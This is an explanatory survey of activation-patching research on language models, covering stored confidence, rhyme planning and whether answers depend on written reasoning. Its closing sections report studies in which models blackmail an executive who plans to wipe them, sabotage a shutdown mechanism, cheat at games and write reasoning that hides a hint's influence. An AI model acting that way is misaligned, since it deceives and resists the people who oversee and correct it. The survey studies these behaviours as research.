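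The researchers compared three tokens: the line break; the final colon, where the model outputs its rating; and the token just after the line break, which served as a control. The control is almost as close to the answer as the line break is, and it can attend to the whole answer. An effect that appears at the line break but not at the control therefore can't come merely from disturbing a vector near the answer.

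They first built a steering vector by averaging the activations for the 25 highest-rated answers and subtracting the average for the 25 lowest-rated. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the strongest effects at layers 21–25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30–35, and steering at the control token had no effect.

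The patching experiment used 200 answers that Gemma had rated highly. Replacing the input vectors of each answer's tokens with averages from other questions lowered the ratings to the lowest level. Restoring the clean vector at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered −1.4%. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected for the last token of a prompt. More than 24.3% may pass through the line break, because the other layers and tokens were still processing a corrupted answer.

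Noising gave similar results. The researchers replaced the line break's vector with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. This partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly around layer 25. The same replacement at the control token had no effect.

The line break might still hold only a description of the answer, which later tokens use to work out a rating. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues swapped line-break vectors between unrelated questions. Each of 400 high-confidence prompts received the vector from another high-confidence prompt in one run and from a low-confidence prompt in another. They did the same with low-confidence prompts. Swaps within a confidence level show how much a vector from another prompt disrupts the model. Swaps between levels moved the rating towards the donor prompt's level by more than this baseline, and the effect peaked at layer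 26.

The researchers conclude that the vector carries confidence itself. The swap alone doesn't quite prove this, because the vector could instead carry a full description of the donor's question and answer, which would have the same effect if the model evaluated it at later tokens. The steering result makes that explanation less likely, since averaging over 25 answers removes most of what is specific to any one of them.

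### Checking that the patched vectors are normal

Interventions can push a model into states that never occur in ordinary use, so Kumaran and colleagues compared each altered vector with the original. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and the ratio of the vectors' lengths. They compared these values with the natural variation between vectors at the same token in different prompts. For the line break at layer 25, the middle 90% of natural values ran from 0.998 to 1.000 for cosine similarity and from 0.90 to 1.10 for the length ratio.

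Patching, noising and steering at the lower of the two main strengths all gave a similarity of 0.999 and stayed within the normal range of lengths. Steering at the higher strength gave a similarity of 0.992 to 0.994, slightly outside the natural range, although the paper describes all the interventions as within it.

Comparing the line break with the control token is more persuasive than the range. The interventions changed the vectors at both tokens by similar amounts, but only the changes at the line break affected the rating. The range is a fairly weak test because natural vectors at this token are nearly parallel, so a vector can have a high similarity score and still differ from them in an unusual way.

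### Following confidence from the answer to the rating

The team also blocked attention between chosen tokens to trace the information's route, as Geva and colleagues did in their work on facts. The table shows how often blocking attention changed the rating in the full prompt.

| Attention blocked | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon to the control token | About 10% |
| Final colon to the question and answer | About 10% |
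| All later tokens to the line break | 20% |
| All later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
| The same, but the line break can still attend to it | 20% |
| All later tokens to the whole answer | 70% |
| The same, but the line break can still attend to it | 40% |

Blocking the final colon from attending to the question and answer did no more harm than blocking it from attending to the control token. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the on-request account, in which the model attends back to the answer when it outputs a rating. The line break can relay much of the information used for the rating. When only the line break could attend to the last answer token, the share of changed ratings fell from 50% to 20%.

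Blocking the final colon from attending to the line break had no effect in this prompt, probably because the information can travel through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions between them. In a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, the same block changed about 21% of ratings when applied around layers 30–36, compared with about 10% for the control. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, but at layers 22–28. The information therefore moves from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon.

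The model may still do some of the evaluation when it is asked for a rating. The instruction tokens also come after the answer, so the model may evaluate the answer there too. This would help explain why 40% of ratings changed when only the line break could attend to the whole answer. Kumaran and colleagues describe stored confidence as the dominant route in the settings they tested, but not necessarily the only one.

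The line break also affected the confidence rating on a scale of 0 to 100, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping worked at the line break but noising did not. The confidence signal was also readable throughout the written reasoning, especially at the end, so the model could probably retrieve it from there when noising removed it from the line break.

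### Information that is present but unused

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers adjust the weights on labelled examples until the total predicts the label, such as whether the model gave a high rating. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

Using probes, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's confidence ratings reflect more than the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. But probes could also read the confidence signal at the control token, where steering and patching had no effect, so probing alone could not have identified the line break as the token that affects the rating.

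Marks and Tegmark found a similar gap between two probes at the same location. One used the difference between the average true and false activations, and the other used logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier. Both probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. But when Marks and Tegmark used the probes' directions to change the model's true-or-false answers, the difference in averages scored 0.85 and 0.97, as above, while logistic regression scored only 0.33 and 0.52.

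Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, studied four models that accept speech. Their recordings used the same or nearly the same words in different tones, as a question or a statement, or with different emotions. They checked whether the model's audio component preserved the tone, whether the language model's activations distinguished the categories, and whether the answers did. For the answers, they compared the recording with a plain transcript and with a transcript that described the tone in words:

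share used = (recording − plain transcript) / (described transcript − plain transcript)

Each term is the model's success rate at recognising the relevant category. A score of 0% means hearing the recording helped no more than reading the words, and 100% means it helped as much as a written description of the tone.

In seven of the 11 combinations of model and dataset, the tone was readable in the late layers, but the model used it only partly or not at all in its answers. In the most extreme case, DeSTA2.5-Audio's activations separated questions from statements perfectly, yet the model called every recording a statement unless the prompt described the tone, and it scored 0%. The other three models scored 30–36% on that task, although their activations carried less information about the distinction. By contrast, Phi-4-multimodal did badly on emotions mainly because its audio component passed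 on too little information about them.

Peng and Nuchged then patched the last token between recordings with opposite emotions. In all 16 tests on one dataset, the patch moved the model's preference in the predicted direction. Adding a steering vector raised the share of angry recordings that Qwen2.5-Omni recognised from 37% to 100%. But at the strengths needed for full recovery, such interventions also changed the answers for some recordings in the opposite category, so they were pushing the model towards one answer rather than making it better at recognising tone.

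A patch can therefore succeed even when the model underuses the tone. The tone seems to shift the probabilities of the two answers, but often too little to overcome the model's preference for one of them. The logit difference reveals this small shift, while comparing the answers with those for a plain transcript shows how little the tone helps.

### Using the line break to detect errors

Once patching has identified a token that matters, researchers can train a probe on that token's activations to monitor the model. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues returned to the line break after Gemma's answer, this time with a prompt that went on to ask whether the answer was correct. They trained probes to predict the model's verdict from activations at the line break, which comes before that question.

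The probe at layer 30 scored at least 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) at distinguishing wrong answers that Gemma would reject from wrong answers it would accept. The best combination of other signals, such as stated confidence and the probability of the answer's words, scored 0.715. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the probe also predicted whether the new answer would be right, but too weakly to rely on, scoring 0.614 compared with 0.524 for stated confidence.

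Patching confirmed that the line break matters for error detection. The researchers corrupted the answer, which left Gemma almost unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the line break's vector at layer 30 recovered about 74% of that ability. Restoring the vector at either of two later tokens recovered none of it, even though probes could predict from both whether the answer was right.

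Ablating the line break alone had no effect, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. At layer 27, ablating both tokens did more damage than ablating the answer token alone. A monitor can therefore read the signal from the line break, but an intervention meant to remove the signal has to target both tokens.

A stored confidence rating can also be wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that probes on a version of Qwen 2.5 7B could read both the model's accuracy and its stated confidence, but along nearly perpendicular directions. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that the components that write the stated confidence respond to the answer the model has chosen but are largely insensitive to whether that answer is correct. Someone who wants to catch errors should therefore train the probe on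 whether past answers were right, not on how confident the model said it was.

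## Rhyming couplets: where a planned word is held

To complete a rhyming couplet, a model must end the second line on a word that rhymes with the first line and makes sense. It could write the second line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose a word such as "rabbit" before starting the line and write a line that leads to it. If it chooses the word in advance, that choice must be present in the activations at some token the model has already processed, most likely the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

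The line break is more informative than the last word. The vector at the last word has to identify that word whatever the model does next, and the model can compute a rhyme from it at any later token. A line break has no sound of its own, so if changing the vector there changes the rhyme, the model must have stored information about the rhyme at the line break, making it another summary token.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling this planning. The model must have a representation of the future word that causes the model to produce that word (forward planning) and that also shapes the words before it (backward planning).

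### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They studied how the model produced this line using a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. Tracing back from "rabbit", they found features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" fed into them.

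They then suppressed both word features and added one for "green", taken from another poem. They tried this at one token after another, and it changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model no longer wrote "like a" and instead wrote a line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

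Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. The token-by-token test is also limited, because it changed the same few word features at different tokens and never replaced all of the model's activations at "it". The test shows where a planned word takes effect, but not whether the model also gets the rhyme from the first line at later tokens.

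### Changing the last word of the first line

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran that kind of replacement on open models. Their contrastive pairs are first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "The children laughed in bliss" and "The children laughed in joy". The other pairs end in grief and pain, doom and dread, dark and night, and fright and fear. As printed in the paper, each prompt also includes the first three words of the second line, which are the same within each pair.

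They patched the activation at one token and layer at a time from the first prompt into the second, let the model finish the line, and counted how often the line rhymed with the word from the first prompt. For example, when they patched from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt, one line that began "and hoped that" ended "someone would appear".

They drew 20 completions for each of the five pairs at every layer and position. The table shows the results for Qwen3, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The first column of results is for the most effective single layer, and the other two come from a separate experiment that patched every layer at once.

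| Qwen3 model | Last word, best layer | Last word, all layers | Line break, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Interval reaches almost to 0 | 1% (0–5) | 7% (3–14) |
| 1.7B | Interval reaches almost to 0 | 15% (9–23) | 2% (1–7) |
| 4B | 48% (25–72) | 42% (33–52) | 7% (3–14) |
| 8B | 54% (35–72) | 53% (43–62) | 2% (1–7) |
| 14B | 73% (46–97) | 63% (53–72) | 7% (3–14) |
| 32B | 74% (55–93) | 76% (67–83) | 1% (0–5) |

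Patching the last word starts to work at 4 billion parameters and works about three quarters of the time at 32 billion. Single-layer patches at the line break stay at noise level in every model, and no interval exceeds 21%. The 7% figures in the last column are probably chance rhymes, because they do not grow with model size and the smallest model also has a 7% figure.

The single-layer intervals are wide because they are calculated over pairs rather than completions, and there are only five pairs. They overlap between 4 and 32 billion parameters, so the steady rise with size is less certain than the gap between the two tokens. The rise may also simply be due to larger models rhyming more often. Hanna and Ameisen found that small Qwen3 models often fail to rhyme at all, which leaves no rhyme for a patch to redirect.

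Patching the last word was bound to have some effect, since a patch in the earliest layers is much like editing the prompt. Patching the line break could also have changed the rhyme, but Qwen3-32B kept the original one even when the patch covered all layers and so removed everything the line break could pass on about that rhyme.

Two controls make it unlikely that the last-word patches worked merely by disturbing the model. When Ma and Rui replaced the vector with zeros, or with a vector from an unrelated sentence about the weather, the model almost never switched to the other rhyme.

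The information is still present at the line break. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word the model would write. In Qwen3-32B, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. That gap appeared only in the larger Qwen3 models, so someone using only probes could have concluded that planning at the line break emerges with scale. But attention may have copied information about the first line's last word to the line break, a token the model does not use to choose the rhyme.

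### Gemma-3-27B is the exception

The same experiment on four sizes of Llama-3, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, gave the same result as on Qwen3. Last-word patching peaked at 66% in the smallest model and at 85–91% in the others, while no interval at the line break went above 9%. The Gemma-3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters showed no effect at the line break.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line worked well in the early layers, but its success rate dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break began to work at the same depth and peaked at 63% (48–78) in layer 33. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break partway through the network, much as the name moves between tokens in the John and Mary sentences.

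Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads that move the rhyme information from the first line's last word to the line break. They ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to that word, then patched the top few together. Patching three heads had almost no effect, but patching five, in layers 28 and 30, redirected the rhyme 46% of the time. Path patching, which isolates the route from the last word through these heads to the line break, redirected it 57% of the time, nine tenths of what replacing the whole vector achieves. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect. The five heads account for this step, but they do not explain how the model gets from the line break to a suitable word at the end of the next line.

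### Different models or different methods

Anthropic used transcoder features to study a Claude model and found a planned word at the line break. Ma and Rui used patching on open models and mostly found none there. The difference could come from the models or the methods, but other experiments suggest that it comes from the models.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used steering vectors on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each vector was the difference between the average activations for two rhymes, and they added it at a single token. Adding it at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui also used steering as a cross-check, and only Gemma3 27B responded at the line break, at rates of 85–95%.

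In Claude, too, a second method gave a similar result to the first. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. They applied this to the carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the line break mentioned a rabbit, so they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", converted the edited description back into an activation, and steered with the difference at that token only. The edit worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some completions were odd, and the researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

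The most recent test, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), applied Anthropic's procedure to four open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the feature for "around" at the line break made "around" the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not change to match. Jacopin picked features by the words they promote, not by tracing back from a finished poem, so the search could have missed the features that hold a plan.

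Patching doesn't require finding features, so Jacopin replaced the line break's vector at every layer of Gemma 2 2B with the one from a poem whose preceding line ended on a different rhyme. The model used the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch and 4 without it, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

Jacopin leaves open whether larger models would behave differently, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma2 9B uses the line break and the larger Llama-3.1-70B does not. Something about the Gemma models' architecture or training must matter, and nobody has identified it.

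The comparison with Claude is incomplete because none of these studies patched a Claude model using a pair of lines that differ in one word. Patching at both the last word and the line break would show whether Haiku depends on the line break alone or can also use the last word, as the Gemma models can. This experiment requires access to Claude's activations.

The models may also differ in what they store at the line break. The features in Haiku stood for particular words, whereas Ma and Rui counted any word with the right rhyme, so Gemma-3-27B may store a sound there and choose the word later. Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light", which rhyme, and changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Both effects were weaker than those of steering from one rhyme sound to another.

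### Planning ahead or looking back

If Qwen3 does not hold the rhyme at the line break, it may not hold a chosen word anywhere, and could instead go back to the first line when it needs a rhyme. Using transcoders, Hanna and Ameisen found signs of this in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The larger models do little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and bring over features for the sound, such as "-ayed".

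They also replaced the sound features at the end of the first line with those for another rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, not far below its normal rhyming rate of 60%. The words in the middle of the second line also changed, but they did not lead to the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word from both the original and altered versions of that line and steered the model towards the new rhyme again, it produced the rhyme equally often after either version. The model therefore showed forward planning but little sign of backward planning.

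Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They took a finished second line, removed its last word and the whole first line, and asked the model to complete what was left. In all 23 models, including Qwen3, the new ending fitted the original rhyme more often than chance, so the lines do lead towards their rhymes to some degree.

A model can pass this test without choosing its rhyming word before the line begins. If it attends to the earlier text a few words before the end of the line, it can still set up a phrase such as "in the night". In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features that seem to plan short phrases of this kind.

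Changing the rhyme partway through the second line could distinguish the two accounts. The researcher would let the model write half of that line, replace the vectors for the first line's last word with those from the other prompt, and let the model finish. If the model had already chosen its rhyming word and stored the choice elsewhere, the line should still end with the old rhyme. If it is still getting the rhyme from the first line, the new rhyme should appear. Repeating the swap after each word would show when the model stops depending on the first line, and swapping the vectors at the line break would show whether the choice was stored there.

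None of these studies varied the timing in this way. In the closest experiment, Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma3 27B's attention to one or both tokens throughout the second line. The model rhymed poorly when both were blocked but well when either was available, so the two tokens can partly replace each other, as in an OR circuit. In Gemma2 9B, they found two heads that attend to both tokens throughout the second line but affect the model's choice of words only at certain points, usually late in the line.

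Nobody has traced the full computation that takes any of these models from "grief" to a rhyming word several tokens later, but knowing the locations is enough to predict which edits will work. In Qwen3-32B, changing the rhyme requires changing the vector at the last word. Replacing the one at the line break does almost nothing, even though a probe can read the coming rhyme there. In Gemma-3-27B at layer 33, the vector to change is the one at the line break, because it is mostly too late to edit the one at the last word.

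## Chains of thought: whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

In the experiments so far, the model mostly answered within a few words. Many current models first work through the problem in a written chain of thought. Researchers and AI companies read these texts to find out why a model did something and to catch harmful plans. This works only if the answer depends on the written reasoning, but a model could compute its answer internally and write reasoning that doesn't affect it.

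Patching the activations at the reasoning tokens can in principle test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, but the experiment is much harder to set up than one on a fixed sentence.

### Tokens that no longer line up

A model samples each token from its predicted probabilities, and each token affects the ones after it, so two runs soon differ in wording. By the hundredth token, one run may be multiplying two numbers while the other is still restating the question. Copying a vector from one run to the other at that position transfers many differences besides the one under study. If one run has no reasoning, most tokens in the longer run have no counterpart.

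The written words are also an intermediate state of the computation, because the model reads each word back in before it chooses the next. It often repeats this step thousands of times. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. A person needs paper to multiply two long numbers but not to multiply six by five, so Nanda expects written reasoning to matter on hard tasks but not easy ones.

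A patch at one reasoning token can affect the answer directly or by changing the words that follow. The experimenter can keep the later text fixed to measure only the direct effect, or let the model regenerate it to measure both.

### Measuring the damage

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, kept the text fixed. They gave 11 models a long prompt with a question, some reasoning and the answer, and a short prompt without the reasoning. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from the short prompt. They then measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. (This is the natural logarithm of the probability, so a fall of 0.69 halves the probability.)

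Any patch can do some damage, so they also patched the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. They combined the two falls into a score, the CoT Mediation Index:

CMI = (reasoning fall − control fall) / (reasoning fall + control fall)

If the reasoning patch lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control patch lowers it by 0.2, the score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The score is 0 if this calculation gives a negative number or if both falls are tiny. The table shows some of the results on 20 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts.

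| Model | Average score across layers | Share of layers with a score above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 27.03% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 12.66% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 8.21% |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0.00% |

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models can write plausible reasoning while hardly relying on it, and that training for reasoning matters more than model size. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored far higher than phi-4, which is nearly four times as large.

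The experiment is too weak to support these conclusions. The researchers pasted in facts and sub-questions from the dataset instead of having the models write the reasoning. They also did not align the two prompts. They matched tokens by position, but the short prompt has no reasoning between the question and the answer. A reasoning token therefore receives the activation of an unrelated token, or has no counterpart because the short prompt has already ended. The control is also flawed because both prompts begin with the same question, so the activations there are identical and patching them changes nothing.

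A low score at one layer would be ambiguous even in a better experiment, as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge. Attention may already have copied the useful information to other tokens, so damaging the original at that layer would have little effect.

They also tested DialoGPT-large on 20 school maths problems, where the scores ranged from 0 to 0.868. But given only the question, the model assigned the right answer a probability of at most 0.8%, so the scores show how a supplied solution affects a model that could hardly have solved the problems itself.

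### Moving one reasoning state into a direct answer

Another design avoids matching tokens. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used school maths problems that Llama 3.1 8B solves 84.6% of the time with written reasoning and 8.7% when it has to answer at once. They took the residual-stream vector at one reasoning token, patched it into the last token of the direct-answer prompt, and let the model continue. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one such patch led to the right answer. These included all but six of the roughly 200 problems that the model had got wrong with written reasoning.

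The 99.5% figure counts a problem as solved if any patch works, and a typical chain allowed nearly 3,000 attempts. At any one layer, only 18% to 33% of patches succeeded. When the researchers replaced the successful vectors with random ones of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still worked.

It is also unclear what the patches transferred. Patches from tokens in the first quarter of the chain succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter. We would expect the opposite if the vectors carried a worked-out solution. Patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with only 19.2% for the results of calculations. After successful patches from words such as verbs, the model often wrote out its own reasoning, so many patches may just have switched it from answering at once to working step by step.

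Patching from the reasoning for a different problem can test this explanation. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir did this in Qwen2.5-0.5B (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, 2026). Their prompts made the runs with and without reasoning both end with "The answer is", which gave them a point in common. They copied the outputs of attention heads from reasoning tokens to the point just after this phrase. No single head had much effect, but patching many together moved the output towards that of the run with reasoning. Patches from other problems had a weaker effect in the same direction, so part of what the heads carry is not specific to the problem. The search took about 30 seconds for each reasoning token, even in this very small model.

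In a follow-up on 25 tasks, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*) built a direction for each question from its successful and failed patches. Turning the last token's vector towards this direction raised Llama's accuracy without written reasoning from 46% to 85%. But they needed the right answers to tell which patches had succeeded, so the directions may partly encode those answers. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task did not improve accuracy.

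### Patches with a predicted answer

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, designed patches that should produce one particular wrong answer. Their prompts list facts about invented names and ask a question that takes two to six lookups to answer. The model has to write the result of each lookup as a numbered step.

Suppose a prompt contains the facts that Zib's mentor is Grunk, Grunk's neighbour is Plo, and Tarv's neighbour is Wex. The question is who the neighbour of Zib's mentor is. The model writes "Grunk" as step 1 and answers "Plo". In a second prompt, Zib's mentor is Tarv, so the model writes "Tarv" as step 1. Researchers patch the activations at "Tarv" into the first run at "Grunk", then let the model continue. If the model uses what it computed at the written step, it should now answer "Wex". If it works out the answer from the facts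 in the prompt, which have not changed, it should still answer "Plo".

This is a stronger test than measuring a fall in log-probability. Almost any damage can make "Plo" less likely, but there is no particular reason it would make the model choose "Wex" over the other names. The test follows the logic of Geiger and colleagues' interchange interventions, in which a hypothesis predicts the exact output. The fixed format also largely solves the problem of aligning tokens, since each step is a name of at most three tokens. Where two names differed in length, the researchers lined up their last tokens and left out the rest.

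The table shows how often patches in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, produced the predicted answer.

| Patch | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Written step, layer 8 | 76.9% |
| The same activations at random other tokens | 11.3% |
| The underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Written step, after the model has answered | 0% |

Qwen3-4B therefore uses most of its written steps on this task, although it scored zero in *Bypassing the Rationale*. The tasks differ in that a model may already know the answer to a StrategyQA question but can't already know facts about invented names. The later experiment also used reasoning the model wrote itself.

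Patching the best middle layer of Qwen3-1.7B produced the predicted answer 54.8% of the time. The rate fell from 68.4% for problems with two lookups to 29.7% for those with six, while Qwen3-4B's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. The smaller model seems to rely less on its written steps as problems get longer, though only 120 of its 250 runs were correct and well formatted enough to use.

Researchers usually test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did this for the same steps, replacing the written name and letting the model continue. In Qwen3-4B, the answer changed to the predicted one 88.2% of the time. On matched cases, editing produced the predicted answer 11.4 percentage points more often than patching did. Only the edit produced it in 111 cases, and only the patch did in 14. The gap was widest on the easiest problems,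 falling from 20.2 points for two lookups to 6.6 for six.

They conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its reasoning. But some of the gap may exist because the patches did not fully replace the step. An edited name is present from the first layer onward, whereas a patch at layer 8 leaves the old name in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. The patches also left out part of some names. Even patching the original fact produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time, so patching probably could not have scored 88%. The true rate for these steps could lie anywhere between the two measures.

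### Cutting the reasoning and resampling the rest

Researchers can also compare whole chains of thought without using any activations. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) cuts a chain just before a chosen sentence and lets the model write the rest 100 times, then does the same with a cut just after the sentence. If the final answers differ between the two sets, the sentence affects the answer. The tokens don't need to line up, because the comparison uses only the final answers.

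The model often writes much the same sentence again after the first cut, which would hide the sentence's effect. The researchers therefore kept only the continuations that start with a sentence of different meaning:

importance = D[answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original sentence]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical.

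They applied this to 20 chains of thought that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote for hard maths problems. In one, the task was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20, from five digits at four bits each, but the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13 it switched to converting the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19, rose sharply.

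An older test stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This test missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had chosen a better method but not yet done the calculation. Across all the chains, the older test gave the most weight to calculations, while resampling gave more weight to plans and expressions of doubt about earlier work. These plans and doubts often determine the calculations that follow.

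Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average). The two should differ somewhat, because blocking attention is meant to isolate direct effects, while resampling includes effects that pass through other sentences.

Resampling takes a lot of computation. The average chain had 144 sentences, so testing them all takes about 14,400 continuations. A deleted idea may also return later in the text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out. In their scenario, a model reads a company's emails, learns that an executive is about to wipe the model, and finds evidence that the executive is having an affair. Some models blackmail the executive. Sentences about the model's survival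 were easy to remove and had almost no effect on whether it resorted to blackmail, while sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

The same study includes an experiment that closely resembles patching but moves text instead of activations. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They selected chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it, and moved the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had biased the reasoning gradually, and the biased text alone was enough to reproduce much of the hint's effect.

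### Changing the prompt instead of the reasoning

Sometimes changing the prompt is enough. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism while working on maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) investigated whether this behaviour came from a drive to survive.

In the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro requests maths problems one at a time and has to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a warning that the next request will shut the machine down. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if it made that request immediately. They ran each version of the prompt 1,000 times.

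| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The prompt tells the model to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The prompt gives shutdown priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The researchers drew their hypothesis from the model's chain of thought, which mentioned needing to finish the task or save its progress, and then tested it with the prompts. If self-preservation were the main cause of the model's resistance, the threat of being wiped should have increased it, and it should have continued after the task was finished. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, both with the clarified prompts and when the shutdown came after the task.

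Comparing the prompts is a contrastive test that changes only the model's input, but the prompts are not perfectly matched. The version that gave shutdown priority also told the model to keep requesting problems, because the model had sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently to comply. This added instruction may account for some of the rise from 84% to 100%.

The result also depends on the wording. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's models but often did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's prompts worked less well than its own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a later paper covering more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which sets the general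 rules for a session, than when it was in the user's message.

These comparisons explain most of the behaviour in this test without assuming a survival drive, but a model could still have a weak preference for survival that explicit instructions override. A model that resists shutdown only to finish its task is still a safety problem.

### When to look inside

Comparing a model's outputs, without examining its activations, is enough when the question is which instruction or sentence changes the behaviour and the researcher can write the competing explanations as different prompts. In the shutdown study, the team answered its question by reading the reasoning and changing the prompt, so it stopped there. Such comparisons are the only option for outsiders when a model's weights are secret. *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models* (2026), for example, used resampling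 to study why GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheat at games.

Even methods that don't use a model's activations can detect some conclusions it has not yet written down. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models from their activations partway through the chain of thought. On questions that mostly test recall, the probes could predict the answer long before another AI model could infer it from the text. The gap was much smaller on graduate-level science questions. Making the models answer early, which requires no access to activations, revealed much the same pattern.

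Unlike any of these methods, patching can change what the model has computed at a word without changing the word. Editing a word affects every layer at once, so it can't show where the model uses the information. In Qwen3-4B, patching a written step had an effect in the early and middle layers but none by layer 20, so by then the model had already passed on what it needed from that step. Patching can also test information that the model never puts into words, such as the confidence signal that Kumaran and colleagues found at a line break. Editing the text could not have swapped that signal, because the line break looks the same whether or not the model is confident.

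## Patches that give the right answer by the wrong route

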